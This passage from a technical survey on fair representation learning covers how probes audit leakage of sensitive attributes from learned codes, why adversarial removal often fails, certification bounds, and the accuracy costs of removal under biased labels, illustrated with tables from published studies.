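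The score for guessing depends on the data and the measure. If two-thirds of people are men, always guessing "man" is right 67% of the time. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) predicts patients' recorded race from the internal vectors of language models. It uses equal numbers from five categories, so guessing is right 20% of the time. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) treats the probe as a practical substitute for the mutual information I(Z; A). A successful probe proves leakage, but an unsuccessful one doesn't rule it out, because the probe may be too weak to detect the information.

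### Why the training adversary is a poor judge

Adversarial methods already train a network to predict A, but that network's failure does not show that the code is free of information about A. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets for two tasks: predicting whether a deleted emoji was positive or negative, and whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the code. The data contained equal numbers from each group, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

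In the emoji task, Elazar and Goldberg found that race could still be predicted from the encoder's output after adversarial training. The adversary's accuracy for race had fallen to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from chance, but when they froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture on the same tweets, it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 new tweets, accuracy was 59.7%. The next table gives the new network's accuracy for encoders trained with and without an adversary.

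| Task | Attribute | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information, but much less than the adversaries' own scores suggested. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the first figure to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn the emoji task.

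An adversary of a different type can recover even more. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) tested codes from LAFTR on the Adult data. Networks with a single layer of eight neurons, like the one used in training, predicted A with 72.05% accuracy, while a network with three layers of 200 neurons reached 84.58%. Simple preprocessing of the codes from MaxEnt-ARL, another adversarial method, raised the accuracy from 50.00% to 85.18%.

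### How a fresh probe can mislead

A new probe can also exaggerate leakage. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the gender and age experiments on the mention task. On tweets by new authors from the same collection, the probes' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, it was mostly close to 50%, although age on blogs reached 55.1%. Probes for the encoder trained without an adversary did not transfer either, with accuracy for age falling from 67.9% in the original collection to at most 51.0% elsewhere.

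Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people. They did not retest race, so their work does not refute the 59.7% result. Sample-specific patterns can still matter when an organisation publishes codes. In the attack described by He and colleagues, the attacker already knows A for some people in the release and wants to infer it for the others, so the probe doesn't need to work on any other data.

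An audit should at least avoid putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets, because otherwise the probe can recognise individuals instead of groups. *TEMPER* (2026), which audits face-recognition codes, tests its probes only on people absent from training. It also excludes 556 people who share a name with someone in the training data.

The test set must also be large enough to detect small leaks. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest leak worth detecting and calculating the sample size from that. For two groups of equal size, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, its formula gives about 825 test examples to detect an AUC of 0.55 and about 5,150 to detect 0.52. An audit of 200 people could therefore easily miss a small leak.

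The choice of probe matters most when testing edited codes. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tests codes of CT scans with linear models, which are simple and less likely to overfit. But linear erasure is designed to make linear probes fail. Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove age, race and sex together from chest X-ray codes, then trained linear probes and small neural networks on each patient's average code. BiomedCLIP is an encoder trained on biomedical images and text. The table gives AUCs before and after erasure.

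| Encoder and probe | Sex before | Sex after | Race before | Race after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.704 | 0.512 |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.802 | 0.541 |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.804 | 0.666 |

A neural network could predict sex from RAD-DINO's codes almost as well after erasure as before. Even the linear probe reached 0.683, possibly because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to single images, while the probes used averages over each patient's images. A recipient who has several images of the same person can also compute that average.

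Auditors also have to test every vector that others can see. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* probes other summaries of the same model's activations, such as an average over all the words, to check whether training removed information about race from all of the model's output or only from the vector it targeted.

### A large audit of eight methods

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran the most extensive audit of methods designed to hide A. They tested eight methods on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. For each combination of method and dataset, they

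1. split the data into training and test sets in 15 different ways;
2. tried 100 settings for each split and kept the one that predicted Y best;
3. retrained the method with 11 weights on the fairness penalty, from 0 to 1;
4. used automated machine learning, software that searches over many types of predictor, to find the best probe for A.

The experiments took about 225,000 model fits, plus another 110,000 to search for probes. The design implies 7,920 sets of codes, which works out to about 14 candidate probes per set. Most earlier studies trained only a few probes.

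Four of the eight methods, including the Variational Fair Autoencoder, use random codes or quantised codes, which can take only a limited number of values. As the fairness penalty grew, the probes' performance on these codes fell towards chance. The other four methods, including an adversarial method similar to LAFTR and one that penalises maximum mean discrepancy, produce deterministic, continuous codes. The probes' performance on these codes stayed well above chance at many or all penalty weights.

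Comparing BinaryMI with DetBinaryMI helps to explain the difference. BinaryMI gives each unit of the code a random value of 0 or 1, while DetBinaryMI quantises without the randomness. Predictions of the sensitive attribute from either code were close to guessing, so the randomness is not essential.

Methods could still make fair decisions when their codes leaked the sensitive attribute. On COMPAS, for example, the adversarial method made fair decisions from codes that still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when the label Y and the sensitive attribute A are correlated, a weak final classifier can look fair simply because it predicts Y poorly.

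The comparison is not perfectly even. Cerrato and colleagues chose each method's settings with the fairness penalty switched off, which may have disadvantaged methods that need different settings when it is on. They also tested Zemel and colleagues' prototype method with software that returns continuous codes, although the original method assigns people to prototypes at random. Its result may therefore reflect the software.

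### Why a deterministic network can keep everything

Suppose an encoder has no randomness and never gives two different inputs the same code. Then X is in principle recoverable from Z, and anything that predicts A from X can also predict it from Z. Therefore

I(Z; A) = I(X; A),

whatever penalty the designer used in training. Cerrato and colleagues prove this for networks with activation functions such as tanh, which give a different output for every input. The proof also needs weights that keep different inputs apart. A short code can satisfy this requirement. For example, the single number x₁ + √2·x₂ is different for every pair of whole numbers x₁ and x₂.

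The admissions example shows how such a code can look clean. Suppose the encoder receives each applicant's score and group, and computes

Z = X + 10A + 0.001A.

An applicant with an ability of 70 gets the code 70.000 in group 0 and 70.001 in group 1. The groups' codes are so close that a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy is almost zero, and a small adversary would probably not learn to predict the group. But the third decimal place reveals every applicant's group. Such differences may be why simple preprocessing exposed the sensitive information in MaxEnt-ARL's codes.

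Rounding Z to a whole number removes the difference. Having the encoder add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the difference almost undetectable. The best adversary's score falls from 1 to about 0.0004 on LAFTR's scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both remedies work only after training has brought the two groups' codes close together. For example, rounding the raw score to a whole number would not remove its ten-point penalty.

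Real networks can lose information without deliberate noise or rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision. The ReLU activation also maps every negative number to zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. But when Cerrato and colleagues gave the adversarial method ReLU activations, A remained about as easy to predict at every penalty weight, so a network that can discard information does not necessarily learn to discard information about A.

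Modern language models preserve their inputs in the same way. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard language model almost surely computes different vectors at the last word of different texts, both before and after training, if it has smooth activations and starts from random weights. Quantisation can break this result. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two texts with the same vector.

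They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors at every position in one layer. It works from left to right, trying possible next words until one reproduces the observed vector. If a hospital shares these vectors instead of its notes, any recipient who has the model can recover the notes, including any mention of a patient's sex. Recovering the text from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

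### Certificates against every predictor

A certificate limits what any predictor can do with the code, including predictors the auditor never tried. To compute one, Balunović and colleagues train a separate invertible network for each group, f₀ and f₁. Because the networks are invertible, one can calculate how likely each code is in each group from the distribution of the inputs. The best adversary chooses the group in which the code is more likely. If Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of codes, then with the groups weighted equally,

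accuracy of any adversary ≤ (1 + Δ)/2,

and no classifier that uses only the code can have a demographic-parity gap above Δ.

A code produced by invertible networks can still lose information about group membership, because each network is invertible only within its own group and people from different groups can share a code. In the admissions example, f₀(x) = x and f₁(x) = x + 10 give the corrected score. A code of 70 then stands for a score of 70 in group 0 or 60 in group 1, and the two can't be told apart from the code alone. The drawback is that the encoder needs A for every new person.

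The bound assumes that the designer knows the distribution of X in each group, but in practice the designer has to estimate it. If the estimates may be off by ε/2 in each group, Δ can be larger by ε. On Adult, the calculated limit was 61.12%, and the strongest adversary Balunović and colleagues tried reached 59.56%. This supports the estimates on that dataset, but good estimates are much harder to get for images.

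Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid estimating these distributions by allowing only a finite number of codes. Their encoder is a decision tree that tries to separate the labels while keeping the groups mixed, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same code. For codes 1 to k, the best adversary's balanced accuracy, which weights the groups equally, is

S = ½ · Σᵢ max(P(Z = i | A = 0), P(Z = i | A = 1)).

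For birth region in the admissions example, S = ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. The largest possible parity gap is 2S − 1 = 0.6, which a rule that admits everyone from region 1 would reach.

With real data, S is unknown because the sample is finite. Jovanović and colleagues count the members of each group in each leaf, using people who did not help to train the tree, and calculate an upper confidence limit on each group's share. They average these limits over a further set of people and add a margin for sampling error. This gives a number S* such that, with 95% confidence,

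demographic-parity gap of any later classifier ≤ 2S* − 1.

The bound holds for any form of data and any later classifier, provided that the people in the sample are drawn independently from the population on which others will use the code, and that the classifier sees only the code. A lender who also has the applicant's name can exceed the bound.

On health-insurance records with age as A, one classifier had a measured gap of 26.2 percentage points and a certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same codes, half of them deliberately unfair, and all had gaps below the limit. The guarantee can be much looser when someone uses a code for a new task. For one diagnosis, the most accurate result with a measured gap of at most 20 points had a certified limit of 73, so a valid certificate can still permit a very unfair classifier.

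### Published codes and codes inside one system

A probe measures what someone could recover from the code, which may differ from what a particular predictor uses. Suppose a code contains the corrected score and the applicant's group, and the university admits everyone with a corrected score of at least 65. A probe identifies the group every time, but the admission decision doesn't depend on it and is counterfactually fair.

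Sex could be predicted almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's codes for the chest X-rays. Yet Askari and Golnari found that diagnostic classifiers trained on those codes misclassified sick men and women as healthy at nearly equal rates. The classifiers may have used sex very little, but the rates could also be nearly equal if they used it in ways whose effects cancelled out.

If the code stays inside one system, the operator can test the decisions directly, which matters more than probing the code. A probe is still useful as a warning that a retrained predictor could start to use A. Cerrato and colleagues argue that simpler, more transparent methods may be better for a single high-stakes decision. They argue that the main advantage of a fair code is that a trusted party can hand it to others.

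Once an organisation publishes a code, it no longer controls which predictors are trained on it. A recipient may train a nonlinear model, use the code for an unrelated decision or discriminate on purpose, so it matters whether the sensitive attribute can be recovered from the code, even if the publisher's own classifier is fair. The organisation should test for this with the strongest probes it can, or use a certificate.

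Hiding A does not remove other privacy risks. Askari and Golnari also tested whether an attacker could tell from a diagnostic classifier's outputs which patients were in its training data. For neural networks trained on RAD-DINO's codes, the attack had an AUC of 0.907 before LEACE and 0.913 after. Knowing how clearly a patient's code revealed sex, race or age also did not help predict which patients were vulnerable to the attack.

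### What an audit of A cannot show

A probe measures association, so it counts information that the label itself reveals. In the admissions example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass the first year. He and colleagues show that the best AUC for predicting A from a binary label alone is

½ + ½ · |P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)|,

which is 0.60 here. A code that contains only the correct label would therefore fail an audit that demanded 0.5.

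Using 0.60 as the standard does not solve the problem. An AUC above the label's value proves that the code reveals more than the label does, but a lower AUC does not prove that it reveals nothing more. In the hospital data, the diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube with an AUC of about 0.885. A probe given only the LEACE-edited codes scored lower, so the codes would pass this test. But a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. therefore recommend testing within each label.

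Testing within labels does not solve the problem of non-descendants that correlate with A. Like the training penalties, a probe does not distinguish birth region from the faulty test score, which A affects. An auditor who knows that A does not cause region could test among applicants from the same region. Region then cannot help a probe identify the group, but the best probe still does so from the faulty score with a balanced accuracy of 67%. This test requires a record of region and the causal knowledge that an ordinary audit leaves out.

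A code can also pass every probe even when A's effects remain. For data with a finite number of possible inputs, Balunović and colleagues minimise Δ by ranking the inputs in each group by how common they are, then giving the same code to inputs with the same rank. In the admissions example, all three scores are equally common in each group, so every one-to-one pairing gives Δ = 0. One pairing matches a score of 80 in group 0 with 70 in group 1, and both scores correspond to an ability of 80. Another matches 80 in group 0 with 50 in group 1, so the most able applicants in one group get the same code as the least able in the other. Both codes limit every adversary to 50% accuracy. To tell the two codes apart, an auditor would need to know what each applicant would have scored in the other group.

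## What removal costs and when it helps

Hiding the sensitive attribute A usually makes predictions less accurate, because the information that reveals A may also help to predict the label Y. How much accuracy a designer must give up depends on the fairness target, and the loss may be smaller than it looks if the recorded labels are biased.

### The base-rate bound

A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Every predictor based only on a code that is independent of A satisfies demographic parity, so the bound applies to it.

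Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, e₀ and e₁ the error rates, and r the share of each group that gets a positive prediction. Within a group, r can differ from the base rate only if some predictions are wrong, so |p₀ − r| ≤ e₀ and |p₁ − r| ≤ e₁. Parity makes r the same in both groups, and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The designer's choice of the shared admission rate r affects which group bears the errors. Admitting 40% of each group gives both an error rate of at least 10%. Admitting 50% of each can avoid errors in group 0 but gives group 1 an error rate of at least 20%. If group 1 is a tenth of the population, the overall error rate can then be only 2%, which hides the harm to the minority.

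The bound is zero when the base rates are equal, but removal can still reduce accuracy. In the earlier example where the encoder received only the sum of two coin flips, Y + A, requiring parity lowers the best possible accuracy from 75% to 50%.

If parity holds only approximately, one subtracts the remaining gap from the bound:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − demographic-parity gap.

Allowing a parity gap of 0.05 in the example lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates from 0.2 to 0.15. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult income data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. With those rates, exact parity requires the error rates for men and women to add up to at least 0.197.

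| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Removing most of the gap lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the last step lowered it by a further 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap. The bound predicts neither result. The ordinary network already made more errors than parity requires, so training could reduce the gap largely by changing which people the network misclassified.

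Equalized odds has no such bound, because it permits perfect prediction. But a designer cannot get close to both targets at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show. A simple version follows from an identity in their proof. If the parity gap and the gaps in both error rates are at most t, then in either group

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ 2t / |p₀ − p₁|.

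With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.02, a predictor's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 20 percentage points, so it predicts poorly.

### The cost of counterfactual fairness

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the corresponding cost for counterfactual fairness. They assume that the background variables U are independent of A, and that A and X together determine U exactly. Let x₀ and x₁ be the features that the same person would have in each group, and m(x, a) the best unrestricted prediction of Y. Then the best counterfactually fair prediction is

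P(A = 0) · m(x₀, 0) + P(A = 1) · m(x₁, 1).

The result is the same whichever group the person actually belongs to. Zuo and colleagues' symmetric code averages a person's features, whereas this method averages the predictions. Compared with the best unrestricted predictor, it increases the mean squared error by

P(A = 0) · P(A = 1) · E[(E(Y | U, A = 1) − E(Y | U, A = 0))²].

With cross-entropy loss, the increase is I(A; Y | U). Both are zero when A adds no information about the label once we know the person's background.

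This differs from the cost of parity. In the admissions example, where the groups' pass rates are 60% and 40%, parity requires error rates that add up to at least 0.2. Counterfactual fairness costs nothing, because the rule based on ability and birth region meets it without any errors. (Region is correlated with group, which breaks the first assumption, but the conclusion still holds here.)

Counterfactual fairness does make predictions less accurate if Y records the later examination with the ten-point fault. Applicants with an ability of 70 then pass in group 0 and fail in group 1. If the groups are equal in size, the best fair prediction for these applicants is 0.5 in both groups. A third of applicants have this ability, so the mean squared error rises by ¼ × ⅓ = 0.083, and the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 83%.

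These results require the true counterfactuals. Suppose instead that the estimated features are off by at most d, and that a change of one unit in the features changes the prediction by at most L. Zhou and colleagues prove that a person's prediction then changes by at most Ld on average when one changes their group. If test scores are off by at most five points and each point changes the prediction by at most 0.02, the limit is 0.1. The mean squared error exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most

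P(A = 0) · P(A = 1) · (L²d² + 2LdD),

where D is the average absolute difference that A makes to the expected label for people with the same background. For equal groups and D = 0.2, this is 0.0125. A yes-or-no decision has no such protection, because a tiny error can move an applicant across the cutoff.

Finding d is harder. The two decoders described earlier fit the same test scores perfectly, but their counterfactuals differ by twice the distance between an applicant's score and the group's average. If scores are Gaussian, this difference has no maximum, so the theorem sets no limit if the designer has chosen the wrong decoder.

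Zhou and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true counterfactuals. It had the lowest error of the perfectly fair methods, and it remained the best after they added noise to the counterfactuals. They also used a generative model to simulate the law school data, with gender as A. On this data, a version that also trained on estimated counterfactuals was fairer and more accurate than either the symmetric code or a predictor based only on background variables. Ordinary training was even more accurate but the least fair.

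### Whether removal can be both effective and harmless

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, make a more general argument against removal. They divide the input into features X_Y that the true condition causes, such as a skin lesion, and features X_A that the sensitive attribute causes, such as skin colour. They call data unbiased if X_A does not help predict the label given X_Y. Removal is effective if the fair code contains no information about A in the training data while an ordinary code contains some. It is harmless if the fair code contains as much information about Y in the test data as the whole input does.

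Their proof has four steps:

1. A code that is independent of A can depend only on X_Y.
2. Ordinary training stores only what helps to predict Y. If an ordinary code contains information about A, then X_A must help to predict Y, so the training data are biased.
3. If a code that depends only on X_Y loses nothing about Y, then X_A must not help to predict Y in the test data, so the test data are unbiased.
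4. The training and test data therefore have different distributions.

Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data. The argument implies that, on such a benchmark, either there is no sensitive information to remove or removing it can lower accuracy.

Step 2 assumes a well-trained model and unlimited data. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model trained on too little data may store irrelevant information about A, and that removing it could then help.

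A larger problem with Step 1 is that a code can depend on X_A and still be independent of A, because two influences can cancel. Suppose the encoder receives the faulty test score X and the applicant's group A, ability has the same distribution in both groups, and Y records whether ability is at least 70. An ordinary encoder may store both inputs, since it needs both to predict Y. The corrected score X + 10A also depends on both, yet it is independent of A and predicts Y perfectly. Removal is then effective and harmless on a single distribution, which contradicts the theorem.

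A narrower result survives. Suppose that X contains A, or at least that A adds nothing to what X reveals about the label. If a code Z loses no information about Y, then Y is independent of A given Z. If Z is also independent of A, then for every group a,

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | Z = z) · P(Z = z).

The right side doesn't depend on a, so the base rates must be equal. If they differ, a code that hides A completely loses information about the label Y. Whether or not they differ, no code can contain more information about Y than X does, so removing information about A cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on data like the training data.

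The proof does not apply directly to codes with several parts, such as those of FFVAE or CAD-VAE, because the whole code is allowed to contain A and so can keep all the information about the label. The narrower result applies to the parts that a predictor uses. In the admissions example, a predictor must use the shared part to be perfectly accurate, so it can't also be independent of A. Dividing the code lets each user choose between perfect accuracy and independence later, but it doesn't remove the need to choose.

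The proof also does not cover codes that are independent of A only among people with the same label, or counterfactually fair codes that keep variables such as region, which correlate with A but are not caused by it.

### Experiments on medical images

Jones and colleagues also tested removal on two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin photographs and one of retinal images. The attributes were sex, race, age and skin type. Some datasets record more than one of these, which gives eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Each task was to distinguish patients with any recorded disease from the rest.

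They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each dataset by altering half of the sick patients in one group, which they regard as disadvantaged:

- **Presentation:** they blurred the patients' images, so the disease looked different in that group.
- **Prevalence:** they deleted the patients, so the disease seemed rarer.
- **Annotation:** they relabelled the patients as healthy.

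They trained models with three methods on all four versions, using five random seeds each, for 660 runs. The first method was ordinary training, and the second used an adversary to hide A. The third, from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), hides A only among people with the same label.

When the training and test data both came from the original version, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all eleven combinations. When the training data were biased and the test data were not, removal helped the disadvantaged group under only one of the three biases, presentation bias, and only where a classifier could easily predict A from the images. Where A was hard to predict, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. The conditional method showed the same trends.

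A formula in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) may help to explain why it matters how easy A is to predict:

E(Y | X) = Σ_a P(A = a | X) · E(Y | X, A = a).

If an image clearly reveals the patient's group, one of the weights is nearly 1, so an ordinary model in effect learns a separate rule for each group, including any bias injected into one of them. If the image barely reveals the group, the model already uses much the same rule for everyone, so removal has little bias to correct. Jones and colleagues suggest that removal is then more likely to damage features of the disease.

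Later studies of ordinary training fit this explanation. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) finds that, in models that outline structures in images, labelling errors in one group mainly harmed that group when the data encoded group membership. Otherwise, the errors reduced performance overall. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that the more a pretrained network's codes separate two groups, the more accuracy on each group depends on that group's share of the later training data. Where groups are easy to tell apart, collecting more data from the disadvantaged group may therefore be an alternative to removal.

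The injected biases limit what these experiments can prove. Blurring is a crude substitute for a disease that looks different in women and men, and the original datasets probably contain other biases. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats the finding about how easy A is to predict, but it reports the same experiments, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

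### A benchmark with more complete removal

Audits of leakage have shown that a method meant to hide A may also fail to do so. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) suspect that earlier studies reported good results because their methods had left much of the information about A in place. They compared several methods and chose the invertible networks of Balunović and colleagues, which removed this information much more completely. They then trained 1,800 models on five tabular datasets, sometimes deleting positive examples from one group to widen the difference in base rates.

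The next table gives results for three datasets. The precision gap is the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions that are correct.

| Dataset | Code | AUC for Y | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Adult | Independent of A | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Adult | Independent of A given Y | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
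| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Dutch census | Independent of A | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Dutch census | Independent of A given Y | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Communities and Crime | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Communities and Crime | Independent of A | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Communities and Crime | Independent of A given Y | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

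Training for full independence nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it lowered AUC by 0.10 to 0.19 and widened both other gaps. Removing only the dependence that remains after conditioning on the label reduced AUC far less. It narrowed the equalized-odds gap on Adult and, slightly, on the Dutch census, but widened it on Communities and Crime.

The conditional target, independence given the label, also still holds when only base rates change. The distribution of codes in a group is a mix of the codes for each label, weighted by how common the labels are. If a disease becomes more common among women only, the mix changes for women, and a code that was independent of sex may no longer be. It remains independent of sex given the label if sick and healthy patients look the same as before. However, if women with the disease tend to be more seriously ill than men with it, the conditional target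 requires the encoder to remove that difference, which a doctor may need to see.

Some of the loss in predictive performance comes from changing the representation rather than the predictions. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten fairness methods on American census data. In one task, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.812. Zemel and colleagues' prototype representations met limits on the parity gap for several attributes at once, but their AUC was only 0.63. A penalty on the predictions met the same limits with no loss of AUC. However, that penalty only equalises the groups' average scores, which is a much weaker requirement than making the representation independent of the sensitive attributes, and it gives no protection once someone else trains a new predictor.

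### Biased labels

All these losses are measured on the assumption that the recorded label is the right standard. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if past unfairness has shaped the labels, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is really one between fairness and unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) likewise calls the trade-off false when researchers measure accuracy on data they assume is biased.

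The admissions example supports the objection in one case but not in another. We compare the rule that admits everyone with a corrected score of at least 65 with the rule that best predicts each recorded label. For the faulty examination, we assume the outcome that matters is an ability of at least 70.

| Recorded label | Rule | Accuracy on recorded label | Accuracy on true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
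| Faulty examination | Best for the label | 100% | 83% |
| Faulty examination | Corrected score | 83% | 100% |
| First-year result | Best for the label | 100% | 100% |
| First-year result | Corrected score | 83% | 83% |

The fair rule loses 17 points of accuracy on the recorded labels in both cases, so this accuracy can't distinguish them. In the first case the rule makes better decisions because it does not reproduce the fault, while in the second it makes worse ones because birth region does affect who passes.

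Defrance and colleagues tested the objection on a dataset with two labels for each of 856 students, one based on people's guesses about how well the student would do at school and the other on the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged by the guesses but more accurate when judged by the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses also did worse on the actual results, so a benchmark with only biased labels could lead people to choose the wrong method. However, the dataset is small, and the actual results may contain some bias too.

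In the simulations of *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair decision rule was about as useful as an unfair one when judged by the true outcome, but seemed less useful when judged by a biased proxy for that outcome.

The medical-image experiments are less encouraging. In their test of annotation bias, Jones and colleagues trained on labels that had half of one group's sick patients marked as healthy, then tested on the original labels, and removal brought little benefit. Label bias alone is therefore not enough to make removal worthwhile, because hiding the group gives the model no information about which labels are wrong. The tabular results of Parikh and colleagues confirm that removal lowers performance measured against recorded labels, but datasets such as Adult have no second label against which to test the objection.

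*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers often acknowledge biased labels but rarely measure the bias, and that methods for correcting it without a true standard depend on assumptions. To use the objection in a particular case, a designer would need:

- a more trustworthy label for a random sample of people from both groups;
- evidence that the recorded label is wrong more often for one group among people with the same true outcome;
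- a comparison of the fair and ordinary predictors on the trustworthy label, with separate error rates for each group.

The university could get this evidence by giving a random sample of students an examination without the fault. A city with only arrest records cannot measure unrecorded crime this way, so any claim that parity improves its predictions depends on an assumption about how many crimes the police missed in each neighbourhood.
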